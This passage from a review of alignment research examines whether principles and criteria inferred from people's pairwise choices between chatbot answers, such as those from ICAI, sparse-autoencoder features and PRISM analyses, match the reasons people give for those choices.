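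A refined method, ICAI+, tests each proposed principle on up to 100 training comparisons. In most runs, it discards principles that rarely apply or that are right less than 55% of the time when they do. If a principle is right between 55% and 65% of the time, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures.

| Executor | Held-out choices reproduced with ICAI | With ICAI+ |
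|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best combination recovers only part of the pattern. One reason may be that these datasets pool many people's choices. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, no principle about length will predict their choices.

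With ICAI's principles, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs, and exactly one of them was right each time because there are only two possible answers. The language model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about 57% of these disagreements (15.2% of all pairs, against 11.4% for the majority vote). Whatever the language model added to the written principles helped a little, but we can't tell what it was from the list of principles.

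ICAI+ raised the agreement between the transparent rule and the language model from 73.4% to 78.4%. By the same arithmetic, the language model was then right in only about 52% of their disagreements. Refinement's main achievement was therefore that it made the transparent rule nearly as accurate as the language model. It improved the language model's own accuracy by just one point, well within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, rewritten principles also did better than those that had only passed the filter.

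Single decision trees performed poorly, and reading a person's priorities from one can be misleading. A decision tree tests one condition at a time and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd *d*, a tree needs at least 2^((*d* − 1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints, while a priority vote needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to suggest that a person decided by a few priorities, even if she counted up everything in an answer's favour.

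### When models read the same principle differently

The annotator has to interpret each principle before the votes can be combined. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of principles. When two models agreed that an ICAI principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. The figure for ICAI+ was 73.0%, which the paper's introduction mistakenly gives for ICAI. When a single model applied the same principles twice, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even with the randomness of its output set to zero.

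The gap between 72% and 81% suggests that models interpret the words differently, but the weaker models account for much of it. GPT-5.4-nano, which the paper calls the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others on only 65–67% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on an average of 78.6% of votes, nearly as often as one model run twice agreed with itself. These averages come from only three datasets and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that capable models may interpret principles more similarly than the 72% figure implies.

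None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. A better annotator might vote more consistently, and a better executor might reproduce more choices. But if the list doesn't specify how to weigh correctness against brevity, even a stronger model would have to use its own judgement, and several strong models might agree with one another because they had similar training.

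### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A principle that explains one choice can be too specific to explain others. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that ICAI often tailored principles to the pair they came from, and that weak principles survived into later steps. To address this, the paper keeps the principle closest to the centre of each cluster instead of picking one at random.

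Clifford and colleagues' lists have the same problem. One ICAI list for AlpacaEval included a rule to prefer "more specific hashtags". With ICAI+, the first principle for the same dataset favoured the most correct and complete essential information, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This principle applies to far more pairs, and its exception addresses one possible conflict, but the annotator has to decide how much detail is excessive. A principle this broad comes close to an instruction to pick the better answer, which lets the model apply its own standards. The researchers encourage this by telling an uncertain annotator to choose the text that "fits better overall".

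In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to get better principles by starting with more explanations. Language models take on different personas and debate why a person might have preferred one piece of writing to another. The method then draws principles from the competing arguments and gives them to a language model or a decision tree, which uses them to predict preferences. On two collections of choices about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, its predictions were better on average than those from ICAI-style lists or a model that simply deliberated before choosing.

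A debate is a sensible way to find considerations that a single explanation would miss, and creative writing is a good place to try it because readers can like a story for many reasons at once. But the personas still argue about a choice that someone else made. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead have a model propose reasons for choosing each side of a pair, without telling it which side won. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred their lists to the alternatives, which is evidence that the lists are clear or appealing but little evidence of why the readers chose as they did.

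### Explanations that sound right

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which they reduced to 21 common categories. Clarity featured in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then showed 50 people some of the comparisons and asked why someone else had preferred the winning answer. The raters could tick several of six options, which included GPT-4o's explanation and explanations drawn from other parts of the data. They ticked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. The researchers conclude that their categories cover over 90% of people's real preferences.

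That conclusion goes too far, because the raters hadn't made the choices. They were like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who matched the job-application readers' accounts even where those accounts were wrong. The result shows that GPT-4o's explanations fit people's ideas about why someone might like an answer. If the original choosers had liked an answer because it flattered them or appeared on the left, GPT-4o and the raters could both have attributed the choice to clarity. Asking the original choosers would be a better check, though they might be wrong about their reasons too.

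*Beyond Preferences* (2026) shows that even approval can depend on how researchers measure it. People preferred a constitution based partly on human reasons and values over one from ICAI, but showed little preference when they rated the principles one by one.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the list

Clifford and colleagues compared two lists of criteria that ICAI produced from the PRISM data. DeepSeek v3.1 wrote one and reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices with it. GPT-4o mini wrote the other and reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favours answers that express understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships or stay in character. GPT-4o mini's list favours answers that invite further discussion, give advice on cash flow or avoid mentioning failed recipes.

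This looks like the problem of telling size from light in the choices between flats, but the two lists may instead have scored the same because each model mostly relied on its own idea of a good answer. Advice on cash flow can matter in only a few of PRISM's conversations, so much of the list that includes it was probably irrelevant to most of the choices it was supposed to explain. Under a majority vote, which leaves less room for a model's own judgment, the first list scored 65.2% and the second 60.8%, although with 400 test pairs a gap that size could be chance.

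A clearer example is the list of 30 principles that DeepSeek v3.1 wrote from 520 AlpacaEval choices. A typical principle applied to about two of those choices and was right both times. At least half of the principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs. A majority vote using the list scored 61.7%, while DeepSeek scored 68.0% when it read the list and judged the pairs itself.

To measure how much a list of criteria helps a model predict someone's choices, researchers can compare its predictions using that person's list, someone else's list, and no list. Findeis and colleagues did this for two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 12 and 9 choices. GPT-4o matched 10 of the first user's 12 choices without a list, 10 on average with the second user's list, and about 11 with the first user's own list. Her own list added only about one match, even though the researchers had written it from the same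 12 choices.

The effect was larger for a group of PRISM participants from one region of the world. GPT-4o reproduced 58% of the group's choices without a list, 50% with another group's list and 77% with the group's own, which consisted mostly of criteria favoring concise answers. The group's own list seems to have helped substantially, even allowing for the fact that the researchers again tested it on the choices they had written it from.

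But in all 30 of those pairs, the answer people chose came from the same language model, Mistral-7b, because the researchers wanted to know why the group liked it. Any other trait that distinguished Mistral-7b's answers would have explained the choices as well as conciseness did. For example, the group may have liked the tone of answers that also happened to be short. To test this, researchers would have to offer the group long answers in Mistral-7b's tone and short answers in a different tone.

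## Do inferred criteria match the reasons annotators give?

A list of principles can reproduce many of people's choices even if those people would not recognise the principles as their reasons. Two recent studies look for this mismatch by comparing the patterns in people's choices with what the same people said about those choices.

### Finding the differences between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for criteria in pairs of chatbot answers, without first listing candidates or asking a language model to explain anyone's choice. A program turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The resulting numbers contain information about how the answers differ, but nobody can interpret them.

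A sparse autoencoder makes the differences between two answers readable. This small neural network learns to rebuild each set of differences from a limited number of features. Movva and colleagues use 32 features for a whole dataset and an average of about four for each pair. With so few available, the network rebuilds the differences best if each feature captures one that recurs in many pairs, such as a list in one answer and a paragraph in the other. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. A value of zero means that the feature is inactive and the two answers hardly differ in that respect.

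GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and describes the difference in words. A smaller model checks the description by using it to judge which answer has more of the feature in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these judgements correlate reliably with its values. The average correlation was 0.33, so many descriptions fit their features loosely.

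Nobody's choices have played any part so far. They come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, *z* is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. The weight β shows whether the feature helps predict choices between answers of the same length. On average across five datasets, the features together improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did.

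A feature can predict choices well and still describe people's reasons poorly. In one dataset, an answer that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. About 75% of the people who made those choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that they were hostile to the environment. The examples suggest more simply that these answers missed the point, and the people choosing would probably say so. For instance, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. The rule "avoid sustainability" predicts that choice, but it would predict the wrong choice on a question about recycling.

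### Explanations the method never saw

That dataset, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). 3,603 people in five countries chose the best of four chatbot answers, and for 44% of the comparisons they also wrote down why. Movva and colleagues didn't use these explanations to find their features, so they could use them to test whether the features matched people's stated reasons.

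In a random sample of 5,000 pairs with explanations, GPT-5 classified 60.4% of the explanations as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features. The figure was 33.3% when four random inactive features were used instead.

The second figure shows how easily an explanation can match by accident. Some features are so broad, such as giving direct and practical suggestions, that an explanation may seem to mention them even when the two answers were equally practical. If accidental matches are just as common among active features, and independent of the real ones, about 41% of explanations contain a real match:

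$$\frac{60.4 - 33.3}{100 - 33.3} \approx 0.41$$

Even that may be an overestimate. The feature for practical suggestions was active in 24% of pairs and one about food in 7%, so the first was more than three times as likely to be among a pair's active features, but slightly less likely to be among the inactive ones. If common features also tend to be broad, the active sets had an advantage unrelated to the specific pair.

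Community Alignment is also a favourable dataset for finding matches. Its answers came from a single language model prompted to express different values, which makes the differences easier to notice and name. People also audited the explanations, which may have encouraged annotators to mention something an auditor could find in the text.

### Naming a difference without acting on it

A more basic limitation is that the test's result hardly depends on what people chose. The autoencoder finds a pair's active features by comparing the two answers, so the same features would be active whichever answer the person picked. Movva and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore direction, so "I liked the list" and "I disliked the list" would both match a feature about lists.

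The match rate therefore shows that people's explanations often mention a real difference between the answers, but not that the difference influenced their choice. People who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen also pointed to things they could see in it, such as a woman's earrings, so their explanations would have matched by this standard.

Movva and colleagues give six examples of matches. The last column below shows how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning across the whole dataset.

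| What the person wrote about the answer, in brief | Feature it matched | Effect on winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The list format made it easier to read | Uses a list, not prose | +48 |
| It gave helpful, practical tips | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| It started a beginner on basic shapes | Recommends gradual preparation | +13 |
| It gave different requirements for different jobs | Makes the answer depend on circumstances | +1 |
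| It described a bohemian neighbourhood | Recommends less well-known options | −7 |
| It described the social side of the area | Emphasises community or social ties | −20 |

In the last two rows, the person seems to have liked something that usually counted against an answer. These two people may have had unusual tastes. Tastes can vary widely, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although most people strongly preferred lists. The two people may also have noticed and mentioned the neighbourhood or the social life but chosen the answer for another reason. A match counts the same in either case.

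A better control would compare features that are equally visible but differ in how much they matter to the person. Suppose one answer has a list and mentions sustainability, and the other does neither. An analyst could use an annotator's other choices to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, then check whether she names the one with more weight in her explanation and correctly says whether it counted for or against the answer. Comparing features that predict choices with features that don't would be simpler, but 29 of the 31 features in this dataset predict choices to some extent.

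Strangers could provide a second control. They would see the two answers and the woman's choice, then explain why she made it. If their explanations matched her weights as well as her own did, hers would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson used this comparison, and in studies of self-insight the choosers' explanations sometimes match better than the strangers' do.

The most direct control would be to edit the answer itself. If an annotator says she chose an answer for its list, the researcher could rewrite the list as a paragraph with the same content and offer the pair again to her or to people with similar weights. If they choose the edited answer just as often, the list probably made no difference. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features affect people's choices, and neither the regression nor the match rate can show whether they do.

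### What people said mattered before they chose

Other researchers have used the PRISM dataset to compare people's choices with priorities they stated in advance. To build it, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from many countries how important various qualities were in an AI system, such as being factual, safe or creative (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants then talked with language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

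After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first answer on the same qualities, and rated how much each had mattered in their choice. PRISM therefore records what people said they wanted, which answers they scored highly, how they rated their favourite and why they said they chose it.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 first answers from 21 language models, scored by 1,396 of these people. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same message, so people who score everything highly and questions that are hard to answer can't distort the results.

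Chen and colleagues found that length, which the survey did not ask about, was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for eleven other measures, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and phrases typical of refusals lowered the score by 2.14. Among the text measures of qualities the survey did ask about, relevance to the person's message was the strongest predictor, adding 3.69 points. Cautious phrases, which the researchers counted as a sign of safety, added 0.05.

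The models in PRISM dated from late 2023, and a length limit kept their answers short, with a median of 57 words. About 13% of the answers broke off mid-sentence. People who liked longer answers in PRISM may not like the much longer ones that chatbots can write now.

### Three measures of the same quality

If people do what they say, those who put factual accuracy first should reward it more than others do. To test this, an analyst has to decide what counts as factual, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

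- A **text measure** uses one property of the wording. For factual answers, it is the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words.
- A **combined measure** adds up all twelve properties of the text, including length, with weights fitted to predict how factual people said their favourite answers were.
- A **reputation measure** ignores the wording of the answer. It is the average rating for factual accuracy that other participants gave to the model that wrote it.

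Chen and colleagues then estimated how much more a person rewarded each quality if she had given it higher priority than the others. The average increase across seven qualities was 0.00 points for the text measures, 0.33 for the combined measures and 0.85 for the reputation measures.

These numbers are points on the 100-point scale, not correlations. Suppose Ana's relative priority for safety is one standard deviation higher than Ben's, and other people rate one model a standard deviation higher than another for safety. The average of 0.85 means Ana would favour the safer model by 0.85 points more than Ben would. This is reliably above zero but very small compared with the 52-point range of a typical person's scores for the answers to one message.

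| Quality in the survey | Text measure | Extra reward, text measure | Extra reward, reputation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the message | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Well written and coherent | Few broken-off or repeated passages | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Gives several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | Cautious phrases | 0.32 | 0.88 |
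| Factual and informative | Figures and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creative and inspiring | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.10 | 0.17 |

On the text measures, the average association between people's stated priorities and what they reward is 0.00. This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because most of these measures are poor. Answers with more figures and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to the people who chose them (a standardised association of 0.01), and cautious phrases were no better as a sign of safety. Someone can care a great deal about facts without preferring answers that contain more figures and capitalised words.

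The reputation measures rely on readers' own judgements of each quality, which is closer to what the survey asked about. These measures did worst for answers that reflect "my values", perhaps because other people's opinions are a poor guide to whether a model reflects a particular person's values.

However, the comparison favours reputation, which averages many people's ratings and so avoids much of the noise that pulls the other estimates towards zero. Reputation might also measure general quality, because models rated highly for one priority were usually rated highly for the others (average correlation 0.92). Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the wrong reputation, such as safety with creativity. The average extra reward, which was 0.93 points when they analysed reputation on its own, fell to −0.06. So people who put safety first did favour models known for safety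 in particular, though something else about those models might still have attracted them.

The combined measures fell between the other two, as we would expect if measures work better the closer they come to people's impressions, but neither gap was large enough to rule out chance.

### "More informative" and "longer"

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle and prefers the longer of two answers. She says it was more informative, while an analyst who has fitted a model to her choices says it was longer. Both may be right, because she is reporting an impression and the analyst is reporting a property of the text that may have helped produce that impression.

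Chen and colleagues draw on the lens model from psychology. A reader can't observe informativeness directly, so she forms an impression of it from cues such as length, figures and layout. A survey about her priorities measures the importance of that impression, while a regression on the text finds the cues, so the results can look unrelated even if she knows exactly what she wants.

This is a reasonable defence of people's stated reasons, but unless we can test it, we could use it to excuse almost any mismatch. The woman might give the same reason in three different situations. Padding the longer answer with empty sentences would help us tell the situations apart.

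| Why she preferred the longer answer | Does padding make it seem more informative? | Does padding make her more likely to choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| It contained more useful facts | No | No |
| Its length made it seem to contain more facts | Yes | Yes |
| She likes long answers, and "informative" is an excuse | No | Yes |

In the first situation, her reason is correct, and length predicts her choice only because stating more facts makes an answer longer. In the second, she correctly reports what she thought favoured the answer but misses another reason that influenced her choice. Her stated reason is false only in the third, but the choice data could be identical in all three.

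PRISM can't separate the effect of length from that of informativeness, because nobody padded the answers to make them longer without adding information. People did rate longer answers as slightly more factual and informative. The standardised association was 0.09, or 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used an answer's own length instead of its length relative to its rivals. Both figures may be too low, since people rated only their favourite answers on these qualities, and most ratings were high. Still, this weak association doesn't show that longer answers won because they seemed more informative. Chen and colleagues treat the difference in levels as an explanation that still needs a direct test, and propose an experiment that varies the qualities and the properties of the text independently.

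### Reasons for a particular choice

People's reasons for choosing a particular answer were also much more closely associated with their impressions of it than with its text. Chen and colleagues compared each person's ratings of how much a quality had mattered with their rating of the answer on that quality and with the matching text measure. The standardised association was 0.55 with their rating of the answer, 0.013 with the text measure and 0.026 with length.

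The figure of 0.55 is hard to interpret because participants answered both questions at the end of the conversation, about the same response and in nearly the same words. Someone who has just agreed that a response was factual will find it natural to say she chose it for that reason, and might say so even if she picked it for its neat layout. Chen and colleagues accept that the agreement could come from shared wording or from people reconstructing their reasons after the choice.

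Participants also rated importance differently before the conversations than when explaining particular choices. In the initial survey, they gave factual accuracy an average importance of 88.7 out of 100 and their own values 54.2. As reasons for particular choices, the averages were 79.4 and 67.0. Every quality except values scored lower as a reason than it had in the survey. This may partly reflect the topics, since most of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. But the difference means that an inferred criterion could match the reasons someone gives for her choices and still conflict with her general priorities.

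*Beyond Preferences* reports a similar contrast between two groups. People in a dataset called HelpSteer2 explained particular choices between chatbot answers, while PRISM's participants described in general how an AI system should behave. The table gives the share of comments that contained at least one keyword for each theme.

| Theme | Explanations of particular choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
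| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

People who explain a choice may care just as much about fairness but have little reason to mention it if both answers are fair. Similarly, choice data can reveal a criterion only if the options differ on it.

### When people did mention length

PRISM's survey didn't ask people to rate length, but they could mention it in their written comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these comments and found that 24% of people had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones.

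These requests matched the scores, in that people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. On average, people scored a response 5.56 points higher for each extra standard deviation of length. In the fitted model, this increase was about 3 points smaller for someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations than for someone who never mentioned length. The link was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining scores they had already given. The relative priorities people gave in the survey added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length.

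This is the best evidence in either study that a stated reason and an inferred criterion can agree. People described a property of the text, the analysts measured that same property, and the direction mattered. But the search rules were crude. They caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader found, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged weren't requests. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no detectable link with the weight on length.

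### Why knowing the person barely helped

If stated reasons describe what someone rewards, they should help predict her next choice. Chen and colleagues started with a model that gave everyone the same weights, and it picked the higher-scoring of two held-out answers 65.8% of the time. They then added information about the person.

| What they added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
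| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, with the text measures | −0.23 |
| Reasons from the person's other conversations | −0.17 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, with the reputation measures | +0.02 |
| Written comments about length and layout | +0.13 |
| A better model for everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 |

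The gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction per 770 pairs. The better general model, which allows for more complex patterns, gained one per 90.

People's own past scores didn't help either, so we can't conclude that their reasons are worthless. A typical participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and fitted weights to each half, the average correlation between the two sets was 0.02. We would learn almost nothing about someone by finding that her stated reasons didn't match weights this unstable.

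People's preferences probably differ in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. But in simulations with differences of this size, the two halves of a person's record correlated at only 0.04 for length. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later, and according to Chen and colleagues, training a model on one person's preferences worked only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

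### Designers who gave opposite reasons

Records of one person's choices do help when they are long enough. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. On average, two designers agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices better than models trained on about 20 times as much data from the whole group.

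Peng and colleagues then picked 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and 13 of the designers explained all their choices for those pairs. Designers who chose differently often pointed to the same difference. On one screen, some praised a light theme as legible and trustworthy, while others thought a darker one looked more premium. Some wanted a short, calm list of options, and others wanted to see everything at once.

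A test like the one Movva and colleagues used would count both sides as a match, since both mention the theme. A model fitted to the whole group might give darkness a weight near zero because the two camps cancel out, and it would then miss a reason nearly everyone gave. The designers' words also include both levels of description. "Dark" is a property an analyst could measure on the screen, while "premium" and "trustworthy" are impressions the darkness gave to different people.

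These explanations have the usual weakness of reasons collected afterwards, because the designers could see their earlier choices as they wrote. But each designer had judged 600 pairs, so an analyst could check whether those who praised dark themes as premium also chose dark screens in other pairs, and whether those who called light themes trustworthy chose light ones. If the two groups' choices differed as their explanations imply, that would be much stronger evidence for these explanations than finding that both groups had mentioned the theme.

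## What asking for reasons adds to watching choices

The larger flat was always brighter by the same amount, so years of choices couldn't show whether the woman cared about size or light, but the estate agent could ask her. Suppose he thinks both explanations are equally likely. If light is her real reason, she says "light" 80% of the time. If size is her real reason, she still says "light" 40% of the time, because it sounds more discerning. Her answers would be wrong 30% of the time, but they would still help him. If she says "light", the probability that light is her reason rises from 50% to 67%, and if she says "size", the probability that size is her reason rises from 50% to 75%.

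Researchers who take this view accept that people misreport their reasons, but object to using choice data alone. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, argue that decision scientists adopted economists' assumption that what people say carries little weight as evidence, and so needed more choices to infer people's reasons than anyone can sensibly make in one sitting.

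A report can help even if it is unreliable, as long as it varies with the person's reason. If the woman would say "light" 80% of the time whatever her reason, the agent would learn nothing about her reason from her answer. The PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight, so their reports met this condition.

### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this idea into reward learning in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, and also which one's colour or shape they preferred. If someone says which features mattered to her choice, the method assumes that the others didn't, and creates new training examples by swapping the features she didn't mention.

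For the flats, this would produce the missing comparison. The woman picks the large, bright flat over the small, dark one and says she chose it for the light. The program swaps the sizes, which gives a small, bright flat and a large, dark one, and records the bright flat as the winner. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a model that used choices alone. A user study found no significant increase in effort.

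But it is risky to assume that a feature people don't mention doesn't matter to them. The woman may leave out size because she thinks it is too obvious. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings, so this method would have created examples in which position made no difference and trained the model to ignore the one influence the researchers had found.

### Ten named dimensions

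Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to decide which considerations to ask about. For films, the model is given pairs of descriptions and lists reasons for choosing each film. It groups these reasons into themes and turns the themes into ten dimensions, each with a name and two ends. Emotional depth, for example, runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional".

The model then judges which film in a pair has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry model converts these judgements into a score for every film on each quality. Finally, a regression finds how to calculate each score from the 4,096 numbers that describe a film. No step so far uses anyone's choices. Two films now differ by ten named amounts, so the analyst has ten weights to fit for each person instead of thousands.

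In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each participant made 20 choices. Some participants only chose, while others also saw statements after each choice about their preferences on the three dimensions where the options differed most. For example, someone who picked *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* might read that she loves emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change the level of preference it stated, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

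The program averages a person's responses into a target for each weight, then chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

$$\text{misfit to the choices} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

θ stands for the ten weights and θ̄ for the ten targets. The number λ sets the penalty on large weights, and μ sets how strongly a person's edits pull the weights towards their targets. If her choices give no information about humour, her weight on humour settles at μ/(λ + μ) of its target, which is 99.9% when λ is 0.001 and μ is 1. If her choices give a lot of information about humour, the first term can outweigh her edits. Her edits therefore matter most for the weights that her choices don't determine.

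### What the dimensions and the edits achieved

The table shows changes in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points, and ratings, on a six-point scale, of how strongly people preferred the edited summary of their preferences. The dilemma experiment had 450 participants and the film experiment 449, with about 150 in each group.

| Change to the model | Dilemmas: accuracy | Dilemmas: preference for summary | Films: accuracy | Films: preference for summary |
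|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | Not tested | +6.8 | Not tested |
| Adding edits that keep or remove statements | +4.5 | +0.47 | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Adding edits that change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The gains in the first row are large, but random dimensions are easy to beat because most random combinations of 4,096 numbers are meaningless. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that finds the ten directions in which the options vary most, without naming them. The named dimensions did better than these directions on dilemmas but only about as well on films.

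The language model's ten dimensions covered less than half as much of the variation between films as the statistical ones, yet they predicted choices equally well. The model seems to have picked out differences that people care about more than most other differences between films.

The edits had mixed results. They didn't improve accuracy for the film group that could only keep or remove statements, yet this group clearly preferred the edited summaries and rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. The largest gain from edits, 4.5 points, was on dilemmas, where people had the weakest preference for the summary. A developer who judged the method by how much people liked their profiles would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

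People are bound to prefer a summary that leaves out a statement they have just rejected, so their approval can't show whether they were right to reject it. Their 20 choices are also a weak test, because someone can truthfully deny that she loves action films and still pick several when the alternatives look dull.

The accuracy gains also don't measure only what people added. The program takes each suggested level from the option the person has just chosen, so someone who accepts every suggestion without reading it is giving the model her own choices again in another form. That alone might make the estimates of the ten weights more stable, since they are fitted to so few choices. Comparing real edits with those of a simulated participant who accepts every suggestion would show how much of the gain came from people's reasons.

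The edits also helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. With the experiment's settings, models with and without edits became about equally accurate as they saw more choices. So for predicting more choices of the same kind, asking for reasons was mainly a faster way to learn what further choices would have shown. However, two equally accurate models can still have different weights, as with the flats.

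### Whose idea of a plausible reason?

Language models treat small classes as a likelier reason for choosing a college than its place in the alphabet. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that the models learn such expectations from their training text. These expectations could supply part of the assumption about people that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, no record of behaviour can provide. But a model trained on many people's writing may replace an individual's reason with a common one.

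The method still allows for individual differences, because each person's choices and edits determine how much weight to give each consideration the language model selects, and whether that weight is positive or negative. Someone who hates suspense gets a negative weight on it, even if thrillers are popular.

She cannot change the list itself. The text about each film named its director and leading actors, but none of the ten film dimensions covers either. A person who watches anything with her favourite actor will therefore appear to like whatever those films have in common, perhaps adventure. She can reject that statement, but the form has no space for the actor's name.

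The other lists have odder gaps. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas include privacy, efficiency and creativity, but not fairness or harm to others. The researchers picked these ten from a longer list because the options varied most along them, not because people cared about them most. For chatbot answers, the method produced 15 dimensions, including sustainability and historical context but not accuracy. In HelpSteer2, people mentioned factual accuracy in a quarter of their explanations. The researchers haven't tested the chatbot list on people's choices.

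A person may also understand a dimension's name differently from the language model. The description of moral integrity mentions honesty, so the language model would probably give a high score to telling a painful truth. Suppose a woman thinks integrity means keeping a friend's secret, and chooses accordingly. The program may tell her that she downplays moral integrity. If she corrects this to "prioritize", which is true in her sense of the word, the correction pushes the model towards predicting that she will tell, so her honest answer makes the predictions worse.

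Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, had a language model list the costs and benefits, such as staying near family or taking the financially prudent option, in dilemmas posted on Reddit. They scored these costs and benefits on 207 attributes from earlier research, reduced the attributes to a smaller set, and fitted weights to each participant's ratings of eight dilemmas. The fitted weights accounted for 24% of the variation in a person's ratings. A model that used the raw text accounted for 14%, but so did one that used random attributes, because almost anything fits eight ratings fairly well. The attributes scored from the costs and benefits therefore accounted for about 10 percentage points more than random attributes did.

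In two further studies, people listed their thoughts as they considered a dilemma, then marked each thought as a cost or benefit of one of the options. A simple count of these marks accounted for 42% of the variation in preferences in one study and 32% in the other. When a language model marked the same thoughts, the figures fell to 34% and 17%. "I'd be living near my mother" can be a benefit to one person and a cost to another, and the writer knows which she meant. The drop suggests that the way a reason is commonly understood captures a good part of what the person had in mind, but not all of it.

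A language model's list is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask people than for explaining their choices. It can suggest considerations that an analyst would have missed and leave out implausible ones, such as alphabetical order. But it can't establish that any of them influenced a particular person, and it will be least reliable for people whose reasons are unusual.

### Reasons for choosing a lottery

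Lotteries are useful for testing stated reasons because the options have only prizes and probabilities, and researchers can turn many reasons into exact rules. Fuławka and colleagues had 86 people in Berlin choose between two lotteries in each of 20 problems. After every choice, people typed how and why they had made it, usually in about 27 words. The researchers had prepared a list of 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery whose worst outcome is better. They used a language model to classify which of these reasons each explanation contained.

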